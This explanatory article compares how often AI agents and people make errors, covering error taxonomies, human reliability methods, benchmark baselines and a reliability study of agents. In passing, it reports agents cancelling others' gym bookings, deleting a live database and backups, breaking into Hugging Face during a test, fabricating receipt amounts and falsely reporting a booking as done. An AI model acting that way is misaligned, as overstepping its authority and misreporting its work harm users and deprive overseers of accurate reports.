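# How often AI agents make errors that people would not, which errors dominate, and how to weigh them before delegating

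## What an agent error is, and when a person would not have made it

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it take actions through tools over many steps. The model itself produces only text. The software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, running a command or changing a database record, then returns the result to the model and requests the next step. Agents now browse the web, buy things, write and deploy code, send email and move money, as Schneier and Raghavan noted in *AIs as Modern Genies* in September 2026. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the model and harness as one system under test. An error rate therefore describes the two together, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

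Most people who delegate work have years of practice predicting colleagues' mistakes but very little predicting an agent's. They need to know how often agents err and whether their usual checks would catch the errors. Answering both questions requires a definition of error that applies equally to people and programs.

### One run, from instruction to report

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, with its record of actions. Suppose an office manager writes, "Enter this week's supplier invoices in the ledger and tell me which ones exceed the purchase order." The harness combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model writes a plan to list the folder, read each invoice, find its purchase order, enter the invoice amount, and compare it with the order. It then writes a tool call, a line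 of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to open invoice 14. The harness carries out the call and returns the text of the invoice. Calls and results alternate, perhaps sixty times, until the model reports that it has entered 22 invoices and that three exceed their purchase orders.

An error can occur at any of these points. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In the invoice run, the agent might miss the second page of invoice 14 (observation), treat a credit note as a bill (understanding), raise a purchase order to match an invoice instead of flagging the mismatch (decision-making), or enter an amount in the wrong column (action execution). The agent can also err in its final report. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent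 that says a flight is booked when the airline's database may hold no reservation.

Some errors have causes outside the model. A customer-support agent may give generic advice because a request limit blocked its access to the order history, and a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the harness passed on only some of the error messages. A better model would not necessarily fix either problem. Ezell and colleagues also stress that their four categories describe observable flaws and do not assume a human-like mind. The same caution applies when people say that an agent "overlooks" or "decides" something.

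### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong step, while a failure is a task that ends wrong, whether or not an agent's error caused it. An agent that opens the wrong folder and then goes back to the right one has made an error but not failed. An agent can also fail without making an error. Anthropic describes a problem of this kind, found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grading tests look in one particular place, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns that bugs in an evaluation can stop an agent from solving a task, which makes the pass rate understate the agent's ability.

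A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but it is only indirect evidence about the agent's errors. To count errors, somebody has to read the records of the runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out that one wrong step can cascade through the rest of a run, so the visible symptom may appear many steps after the original error.

Luck also makes errors harder to count. James Reason, the psychologist whose work underlies much of modern safety practice, defined error in 1990 as any occasion when a planned sequence of activities misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance (the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* quotes the full definition). *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, gives the example of a sliced golf ball that bounces off a tree and onto the green. The player got the result but did not play correctly.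 By the same reasoning, an agent that guesses a missing figure and happens to be right has still made an error.

An error is harder to define when one party sets the goal and another acts on it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose judging agents by the "reasonable person" standard already used for people, under which a step is wrong if it departs from how such a person would have understood the request. They have since described an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A check for the booking alone would count this as a success, but few people would read the request as permission to cancel anyone else's place. Their proposed measure leaves out plain wrong answers, such as second-quarter figures in place of third-quarter ones, and prompt injection, where an outsider plants text that the agent obeys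 as an instruction. Anyone deciding whether to delegate has to count these failures too, because they also cost money.

Whether an action is an error does not depend on how much harm it causes. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* treats switching on the kettle instead of the toaster as the same kind of error as working the wrong control in a nuclear plant. The outcomes differ mostly because of the circumstances.

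### Reason's classes, and how far they fit

Reason's classification starts from what the person intended. If the plan was sound but the actions did not follow it, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an error of execution, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is an error of memory, such as a nurse forgetting a dose and giving it late. If the actions followed the plan but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake, as when a physician adjusts a dose with the wrong formula. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Reason took up violations after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which operators continued a test knowing that it broke safe operating procedures.

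The same wrong number can be a different class of error depending on its cause. In an example from *Reducing number entry errors*, a wrong figure in an expenses spreadsheet is a slip if the user hit the wrong key, a mistake if the user picked up the wrong receipts, and a violation if the user meant to claim too much.

Much of this carries over to agents. Both people and agents make bad plans, and *Diagnosing with Insights* has a category for decisions that go wrong when the agent carries them out through a tool, which is close to a slip. Reason lists fatigue, fear, heat and noise among the conditions that make human error more likely, but an agent is no more tired at the end of a night of processing invoices than it was at the start.

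Intention is the harder problem, because whether an error is a slip or a mistake depends on what the actor meant to do. Even human errors are hard to classify this way from the finished work alone. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, doubts that anyone can apply a closely related scheme to a finished spreadsheet without having heard its maker think aloud. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which can help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Calling an agent's error a slip seems safe when the record shows a plan to enter 0.5 followed by a tool call that enters 5, but it is a guess without such a record.

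We can likewise identify violations without settling whether an agent has anything like the motives people have for breaking rules, such as saving time, seeking excitement, or finding the rule unworkable. We only need to check whether the agent's instructions contained the rule and whether its action broke it.

### The claim that AI mistakes are strange

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI mistakes are set apart by their "weirdness", not their frequency or severity. They say human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. By their account, a language model's errors are spread more evenly, and it expresses the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. It might be as likely to get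 a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

The difference between agent and human errors matters because existing safeguards are designed around human ones. Casinos rotate dealers before they tire, and surgical teams count their instruments. A safeguard designed on the assumption that errors cluster in hard material will focus there and miss errors in easy material.

The essay gives examples but no measurements. It was published in January 2025 and covers language models in general, most of which then answered questions without tools, so a direct comparison is needed to establish whether today's agents err on easy work. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that models behave like people in some ways. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers to opinion polls. Models lean towards familiar answers, which is close to Reason's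 general rule that people who lack information fall back on whatever is frequent and familiar.

Later writers find the strangeness in how a system pursues a goal rather than in what it believes. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, a reliability specialist discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The specialist sees it less as a mistake than as the pursuit of a goal by means no reasonable teammate would use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects agents to make "alien mistakes" because their cognitive architecture differs from ours, but it gives no rate for such mistakes.

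How strange an error looks also may not indicate how much harm it will do. Any reader would catch the goat-eating cabbage, but an invented, plausible invoice total could sit in the accounts for months. A delegator needs to know how the agent's rate of a given error compares with a person's, however odd the error looks.

### A test by rates

A human-atypical error is an error that competent people, with the same task, information and tools, make far less often than the agent does. Time and incentives have to match as well. For one class of error the comparison is a ratio:

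ratio = (agent errors ÷ agent opportunities) ÷ (human errors ÷ human opportunities)

The denominator is the human error probability, which researchers have estimated for many kinds of work. If the ratio is large, the error is human-atypical. Ten is a workable cut-off, but only a convention. The ratio also does not show how frequent the errors are. If people make one error in a million attempts and agents make one in a hundred thousand, the ratio meets the cut-off, but the difference may not matter. An increase from 20% for people to 60% for agents falls short of the cut-off, yet it would ruin most work.

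Most of the work in comparing agents with people is matching the conditions, and unmatched conditions have misled researchers before. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at subject-verb agreement in deeply nested sentences, after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that both sides should face the same test items. It also recommends testing people who are new to the task, which suits its own subject, learning from a single example, but for delegation the right comparison is with someone who could plausibly hold the job.

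Two invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, an agent and ten trained clerks each copy the amounts from the same 200 photographed receipts into a table. They all have the same image viewer and two hours, may write "unreadable", and know that an "unreadable" entry does less harm than a wrong amount. The agent makes up plausible amounts for eight blurred receipts, a rate of 4%. The clerks make up one amount in 2,000 entries, a rate of 0.05%. The ratio is 80, so the error is human-atypical, but a single human error is weak evidence for the exact figure, since a second would have halved the ratio to 40.

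In the second case, an agent has to quote a price from a folder that holds two undated price lists. It uses the old list in 24 of 50 runs. When 50 experienced clerks get the same folder and nothing else, 20 of them use the old list, so the ratio of agent errors to human errors is 1.2. The agent erred and the customer got a wrong price, but the error is not human-atypical, and dating the lists would help both people and agents. The manager finds the error absurd, but was at the meeting where the new prices were agreed. Judging the agent by what the manager knows would hold it to a standard that people given only the folder would not meet either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this bias alongside the more familiar one of reading human traits into machines.

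An unusual method is not an error either, as long as the result is right and the agent damages nothing in the process. For example, an agent might reach the right total in a way no bookkeeper would.

### Errors that agents avoid

One objection to this test is that it counts the errors agents make and people would not, but ignores the errors people make and agents avoid. A commenter made this point about how people judge AI systems in response to *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimated that American drivers make a fatal error about once in ten billion decisions, based on roughly one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile, and compared this with the far lower reliability of the AI models of its day. Other commenters pointed out that most driving decisions can be corrected by the next one, and that engineers have spent a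 century designing roads, cars and surgical procedures around human weaknesses, which would mean that some of the reliability comes from the job rather than the person.

The objection is right about the accounting. A list of human-atypical errors cannot show that an agent is worse than a person, because it leaves out everything on the other side of the ledger. A fair comparison has room for all four combinations, here with examples from office work:

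| | Common in people | Rare in people |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in agents** | Using the wrong one of two undated price lists | Making up amounts for receipts that are hard to read |
| **Rare in agents** | Mistyping a digit or skipping a row late in a long shift | Deleting a live database and all its backups during a routine task |

The examples are illustrative, and their positions can change with the task or system. There is some evidence for the top right: *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents of that year fabricated data when they struggled to read image-based bills, a trivial job for the human workers. For the bottom left, *Reducing number entry errors* notes that skilled users pay less attention to routine entries and so are more likely to miss their own slips. An agent that copies a column of figures with a script is unlikely to mistype one. *Auditable Human-Agent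 Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found that, in three experiments run by a person and a team of agents, the human's errors were mostly slips, misread status and inaccurate estimates.

The example in the bottom right cell of the table comes from an April 2026 incident that Schneier and Raghavan describe. The error is rare for both agents and people, but its rates could still differ widely. If an agent made it once in a thousand runs and a person once in a hundred thousand, the agent's rate would be a hundred times higher, and the error would be human-atypical despite its place in the table.

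A commenter in the same thread replied to the point about job design that if people are reliable only with training and procedures that an AI system cannot use, people are still the more reliable choice for the job as it stands. This makes the errors in the right-hand column more worrying for a delegator. Offices already double-check typed figures because people mistype them, but few routinely check whether a legible, plausible amount was ever on the receipt.

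## How often people make errors

Panko argued in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) that people notice few of their own errors and so tend to greatly underestimate how many they make. A delegator who estimates the human error rate from memory will probably hold an agent to a standard that none of their colleagues meet. Better estimates come from counting errors in real work and from testing people on the tasks that agents are given, although the results vary a great deal with who did the work and under what conditions.

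### Estimating a rate that nobody has counted

If clerks enter 5,000 amounts and get 60 wrong, their human error probability is 1.2%. When nobody has counted the errors or the work is new, as is often the case, safety engineers start from a nominal rate, which is the usual rate for that type of action under normal conditions. They multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and inexperience.

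The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann set out its final form in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into single actions, finds a nominal error rate for each, and adjusts it for the conditions. Panko reprints the handbook's multipliers for stress and experience with a worked case, in which an experienced worker under optimum stress has a 1.2% probability of error on a dynamic task. Dynamic tasks require diagnosis and decisions, while step-by-step tasks follow a written procedure. The multiplier for a novice, someone with less than six months in the job, is 2, so the novice's estimated error probability is 2.4%. The table below applies the other multipliers to the same 1.2%.

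| Conditions | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step task, optimum stress | ×1 = 1.2% | ×1 = 1.2% |
| Dynamic task, optimum stress | ×1 = 1.2% | ×2 = 2.4% |
| Either task, very low stress | ×2 = 2.4% | ×2 = 2.4% |
| Step-by-step task, moderately high stress | ×2 = 2.4% | ×4 = 4.8% |
| Dynamic task, moderately high stress | ×5 = 6% | ×10 = 12% |

The estimated error rate varies tenfold with conditions alone. Experience at most halves the rate, which is a smaller effect than most people expect, and Panko lists several other studies that found about the same two-to-one ratio.

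HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, works in a similar way. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with its own nominal rate, and decides which of 38 error-producing conditions apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. A condition is seldom present at full strength, so the analyst also gives it a weight between 0 and 1:

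human error probability = nominal rate × [(multiplier₁ − 1) × weight₁ + 1] × [(multiplier₂ − 1) × weight₂ + 1] × …

The HEART method estimates the probability of human error, up to a maximum of 1, by multiplying a task's nominal error rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom, which the analyst weights by how strongly each condition applies. Suppose a clerk enters payments at a nominal error rate of 1% (a figure chosen for illustration) under mild time pressure, weighted 0.2, and with frequent interruptions, weighted 0.5. The factor for time pressure is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3 and the factor for distraction is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the estimate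 is 1% × 3 × 2.5 = 7.5%. A second analyst who gave time pressure a weight of 0.5 would estimate 15%.

The multipliers are uncertain too. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and found only 180 with error data that met their standard. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions, revised six and added two, and they say the size of the effects is more doubtful than their existence. They raised the multiplier for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, while THERP uses a factor of 5 for skilled workers on dynamic tasks under moderately high stress. These methods are good enough to show that a rushed, interrupted newcomer will err several times as often as a settled colleague, but the 7.5% is only a rough estimate.

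### Measured rates for simple and complex work

According to Panko, researchers studying different kinds of work in the 1980s found nearly the same error rates for tasks of similar mental difficulty. He puts the usual error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as writing or calculating. People make errors less often in more mechanical actions.

| Work | Error rate |
|---|---|
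| Typing a character or pointing to a cell | 0.2–0.5% of actions |
| Flipping switches | about 0.5% of actions |
| Spelling | 0.5–2.4% of words |
| Writing code (four large sets of industrial inspections) | 1.9–3.7% of lines |
| Building a spreadsheet alone (14 laboratory studies, 967 people) | 3.9% of cells |

The code and spreadsheet figures come from Panko's 2016 review, the typing figure from his *Thinking is Bad*, and the figure for switches from his *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites his data for spelling. The code rates are probably too low, because inspectors can count only the errors they find. The most recent of the four sets of code rates dates from 2006, and programmers with today's automatic checks may make fewer errors.

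Even error rates this low make an error likely in a long piece of work. If errors are independent and each step is right with probability a, all N steps are right with probability a^N. Someone who gets 98% of formulas right has an 18% chance of at least one error in a spreadsheet with ten formulas and an 87% chance in one with a hundred. This is consistent with intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in actual use, mostly by commercial auditors, which found errors in 94% of them. People can therefore get 98% of formulas right and still leave an error in nearly every large spreadsheet. Comparing a person's error rate per action with an agent's failure rate per task is unfair to the agent, because a task contains many actions.

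People also make different kinds of errors, and the wording of a task can change the mix. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors were faulty logic, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In another, 53% were omissions. The instructions for that task packed the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day into two short sentences, and participants kept leaving one out. An agent given a clearer version of the same instructions would appear less prone to omissions than people are.

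### How people do on agents' own tests

Some researchers who build benchmarks for agents also have people attempt the tasks. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, and asked five computer science graduate students to do 170 tasks on them. The students succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks, including 74.68% of those that required finding information and 81.32% of the others.

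In the recordings, half of the failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for travel time, or from leaving something out, such as giving a customer's name without the email address. In the other half, the students missed the goal of the task entirely. Misreadings and omissions spoiled about 11% of all tasks. This figure is more useful than the overall failure rate for comparison with an agent, because it covers known types of error.

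*VisualWebArena* (2024), a related benchmark in which many tasks involve images, reports that seven college students succeeded on 88.7% of 230 tasks. One student put an item in the shopping cart when the task called for the wishlist. Others searched for a particular post for five or ten minutes, decided the task was impossible and gave up. In many shopping tasks, the students chose a product as the cheapest without looking through all the pages of candidates. These errors come from impatience, and the paper suggests that a strong agent could make fewer of them than people do.

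People succeeded 72.36% of the time on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not used the programs before. In the same set-up, people succeeded 88% of the time on 100 tasks drawn from WebArena, ten points above Zhou and colleagues' figure. Chance could explain part of that gap with samples of this size, and the participants in the two studies may have differed in ability or care.

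A little training changes the score about as much. In *VideoWebArena* (2024), two people attempted each of 74 tasks, one after watching a tutorial and one without. The success rate was 93.1% with the tutorial and 82.6% without it on tasks set in WebArena's sites, and 88.6% and 72.7% on tasks set in VisualWebArena's sites. In both sets, people without the tutorial failed more than twice as often.

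The students' 78% on WebArena is poor evidence that many of its tasks cannot be done, though *WebATLAS* (2025) interprets it that way. Some tasks may be faulty, but Zhou and colleagues watched the recordings and found the students misreading, leaving things out and straying from the task. WebArena also includes deliberately impossible tasks, for which the correct answer is to report that they cannot be done, and the students got all of those right.

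### The argument that people are extremely reliable

Alyssa Vance made the opposite case in the 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents*. Vance argued that machine learning benchmarks measure average performance, whereas driving, flying and surgery depend on worst-case performance, where people do extremely well. The post estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, which is 99.99999999% reliability (the post prints one nine too many). The same method gives roughly one fatal error in a billion for airline pilots, if each flight offers 100 chances to crash. For comparison, Vance cites a text-generating model that the AI safety group Redwood Research had worked to make reliable in the worst case. It reached 99.997%, or about one failure in 33,000.

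The reliability figure has so many nines, and sounds superhuman, mainly because it assumes 100 decisions per mile, few of which are matters of life and death. If one decision per mile could be fatal, the same death toll gives one error in 100 million decisions. That is also one death per 10 million ten-mile trips, or about one per 170 drivers if each drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime.

The comparison also mixes outcomes, because Redwood's figure counts bad outputs and the road figure counts deaths. A commenter pointed out that people are probably worse than image classifiers at recognising things at a glance, but that a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. A count of wrong classifications does not measure this skill of acting cautiously when unsure.

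Much of people's apparent accuracy comes from correcting their errors. One commenter recalled reading, without giving a source, that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to fix it. *Thinking is Bad* cites firmer evidence from a 1984 study by Allwood, who followed students as they solved mathematical problems. The students corrected many of their own errors. Sometimes they suspected that something was wrong, but often they rechecked a step purely as a precaution, and these routine checks revealed errors they had not suspected.

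The design of roads and procedures also deserves part of the credit when people avoid accidents, because design can contribute to the accidents that do happen. NASA's *Human Error, Skilled Performance, and Safety* notes that even the most skilled professionals sometimes err on familiar tasks, and that those who blame the operator after an accident overlook confusing information, poor interfaces and conflicting goals.

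Vance and a commenter also disputed what to count as an error. Vance had included gun accidents, at about 500 deaths for 10 billion rounds sold, and the commenter asked why suicides and murders were missing. Vance answered that intentional killing is more like misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goal, than like error. That distinction is defensible, but it has to apply to both people and agents. Someone who leaves sabotage and theft out of the human record cannot count an agent's deliberate breaches of its instructions as errors, or at least not in the same ratio.

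Vance's central observation still holds. If drivers got one decision in 200 wrong, the rate Panko reports for flipping switches, and made 100 decisions a mile, they would make an error every two miles and about 50 million errors for every death. The assumption is crude, but even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred, people still make a huge number of small errors for each catastrophic one. A low rate of small errors is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent could make half as many small errors as a clerk and still cause more disasters, if fewer of its errors are the kind that the clerk or the rest of the office would have corrected.

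### Choosing the baseline

In the driving thread, one commenter wanted self-driving cars to match a rested, attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Another replied that the right standard depends on whom the machine replaces. Robots that replace every driver should be compared with the average of all drivers, including drunk ones, while robots that replace only taxi drivers should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. Likewise, an agent doing office work should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job.

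Using the wrong human error rate can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent makes more errors than the people it would replace. By the THERP estimates above, an agent that gets 3% of entries wrong on a dynamic task makes two and a half times as many errors as a skilled worker under optimum stress (1.2%), but only a quarter as many as a novice under moderately high stress (12%). A firm that would otherwise give the work to temporary staff at the end of the quarter should use a rate near 12%. If it would otherwise give the work to a bookkeeper with ten years' experience and time to spare, 1.2% is closer.

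Review also changes the human error rate. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. If one colleague checks every cell at that rate, a builder's 3.9% error rate falls to about 1.6%. Software inspectors working alone find 40% to 60% of errors according to Panko's 2008 summary, but only 20% to 40% according to his 2016 summary, while groups find 70% to 80%. An office that double-checks its people's work should compare the checked work with the agent's output after the same check. Comparing unchecked agent output with reviewed human work makes the agent look worse than it is. The opposite mistake is to test people without review, find that the agent beats them, and then drop the reviewer whose corrections had closed the gap. Reviewers also catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Thinking is Bad*,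 Panko puts detection at 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, but near zero for errors in the overall design of a spreadsheet, such as a missing cost.

People's error rates also depend on the time of day and how much they have slept. Bell and Williams found that people are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, when they make 2.4 times as many errors. Each 24 hours of lost sleep adds roughly another 20%. A baseline from volunteers in a quiet room at midday therefore understates the errors of a night shift. But it can overstate the errors of staff who know the software if the volunteers have never seen it, as on OSWorld.

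Recent guidance on AI evaluation covers the details needed to spot such mismatches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers with a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one was infeasible or uninformative and describe any expert judgement they used instead. None of these recommendations is specific to chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

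A delegator can ask the same questions of a vendor who claims "better than human" results. An agent that scores above 72.36% on OSWorld has beaten computer science students using programs that were new to them. That score doesn't show how the agent would compare with someone who has used the same spreadsheet program every working day for years, and the VideoWebArena results suggest that even one tutorial would have raised the students' scores.

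## Measuring how often an agent fails

An agent's success rate is the share of its runs that complete the task correctly. Suppose two agents each process invoices with a success rate of 90%. The steady agent always fails on the same tenth of the invoices, perhaps because it cannot read one supplier's format. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. A test that runs each task once gives both agents about the same score.

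Two measures help distinguish an agent that succeeds reliably from one that succeeds only sometimes. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | 1 − 0.1⁸ = 99.999999% |

If an agent consistently fails on one invoice format, a manager who discovers which format it is can send those invoices to a person and trust the agent with the rest. Running the agent again on the same invoice won't help. If an agent fails erratically, a second attempt usually works, but only if somebody can tell which attempt was right, and success on one invoice this month doesn't guarantee success on the same kind of invoice next month. A vendor who quotes pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of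 k attempts succeeds, is in effect assuming that the customer can tell which attempt is correct.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

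To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, y. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k runs from the y successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high.

Repeating a task uses runs that could have gone to new tasks. With 100 runs of the steady agent, testing 100 different invoices once each gives a success rate with a standard error of 3 points. Testing 20 invoices five times each gives almost 7, because the repeats add no information when every run of an invoice ends the same way. A tester who only wants the average should therefore run more tasks rather than repeat them, but telling a steady agent from an erratic one requires running at least some tasks twice.

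Each of these figures also applies only to the set-up that produced it. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, and that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. After a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, they recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

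### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Its dimensions of reliability come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed, robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, and predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. A separate safety score covers rule violations and their severity.

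The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outputs still vary somewhat at that setting, for instance because a busy server groups calculations differently. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was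 in its result.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How stable the cost, time and number of calls are |
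| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to formats and names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, say, 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence succeed |
| | Discrimination | How often a success got higher confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |

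The overall score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the two action metrics compare only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

### Reading the consistency score

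The formula for outcome consistency gives 1 to a task on which all runs agree and 0 to an even split. With five runs there are only three possible values:

| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

The preprint used a different formula, which gave a score of 0 for four successes in five. It divided the sample variance of the outcomes, 0.2, by p(1 − p), which is 0.16, subtracted the result from 1, and raised the resulting −0.25 to 0. Every other task with mixed results also scored 0, so the old overall score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and credits four readers who noticed the mistake. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

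An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of runs but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds in 79.1%.

The score also tends to be somewhat too high with only five runs. An agent whose outcomes were coin tosses would average 0.2, because five tosses don't always split as evenly as they can and sometimes all land the same way. Princeton reasonably chose the formula to describe the runs it observed, but a person deciding whether to delegate cares about future runs.

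### What the study found

According to Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy rose over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. The newest models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton reports only small reliability gains on τ-bench, and none on GAIA for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

The apparent size of the gap between the two trends depends partly on the scale. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 covers more than half of the distance to a perfect score. No agent scored below 0.84 on robustness, so robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, had little room to rise. The individual metrics are more informative than the overall score.

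Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. A task loses 0.64 if its five runs split 4–1 between success and failure, and 0.96 if they split 3–2. The result therefore changed between runs on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks at the best score, and 47% to 70% at the worst. The agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating their order, which matters to an auditor who expects a fixed procedure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

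Surprisingly, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the researchers reworded the task. An agent with 80% accuracy and a prompt robustness of 0.85 would be 68% accurate on reworded requests with the same meaning. Because the metric compares averages, it can miss changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the agent still scores 1. Anyone testing an agent for an office should use requests written by the people who will send them.

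Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The tracker's most accurate agent succeeds in 80.0% of runs, yet its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Its Brier score is 0.81, worse than the 0.84 it would have earned by stating 80% confidence on every task. A reviewer who checked only the results for which this agent reported low confidence would miss nearly as many failures as one who checked the same number at random.

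The study has clear limits, most of which it lists. It covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, and it ran agents at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they are at settings chosen for accuracy. The τ-bench results depend on only 26 tasks. If most tasks come out the same way each time, an accuracy of 80% on 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, however often the researchers repeat them. The broad pattern across 15 models is more trustworthy than the order of any two models with similar scores.

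### Long tasks and the constant-hazard model

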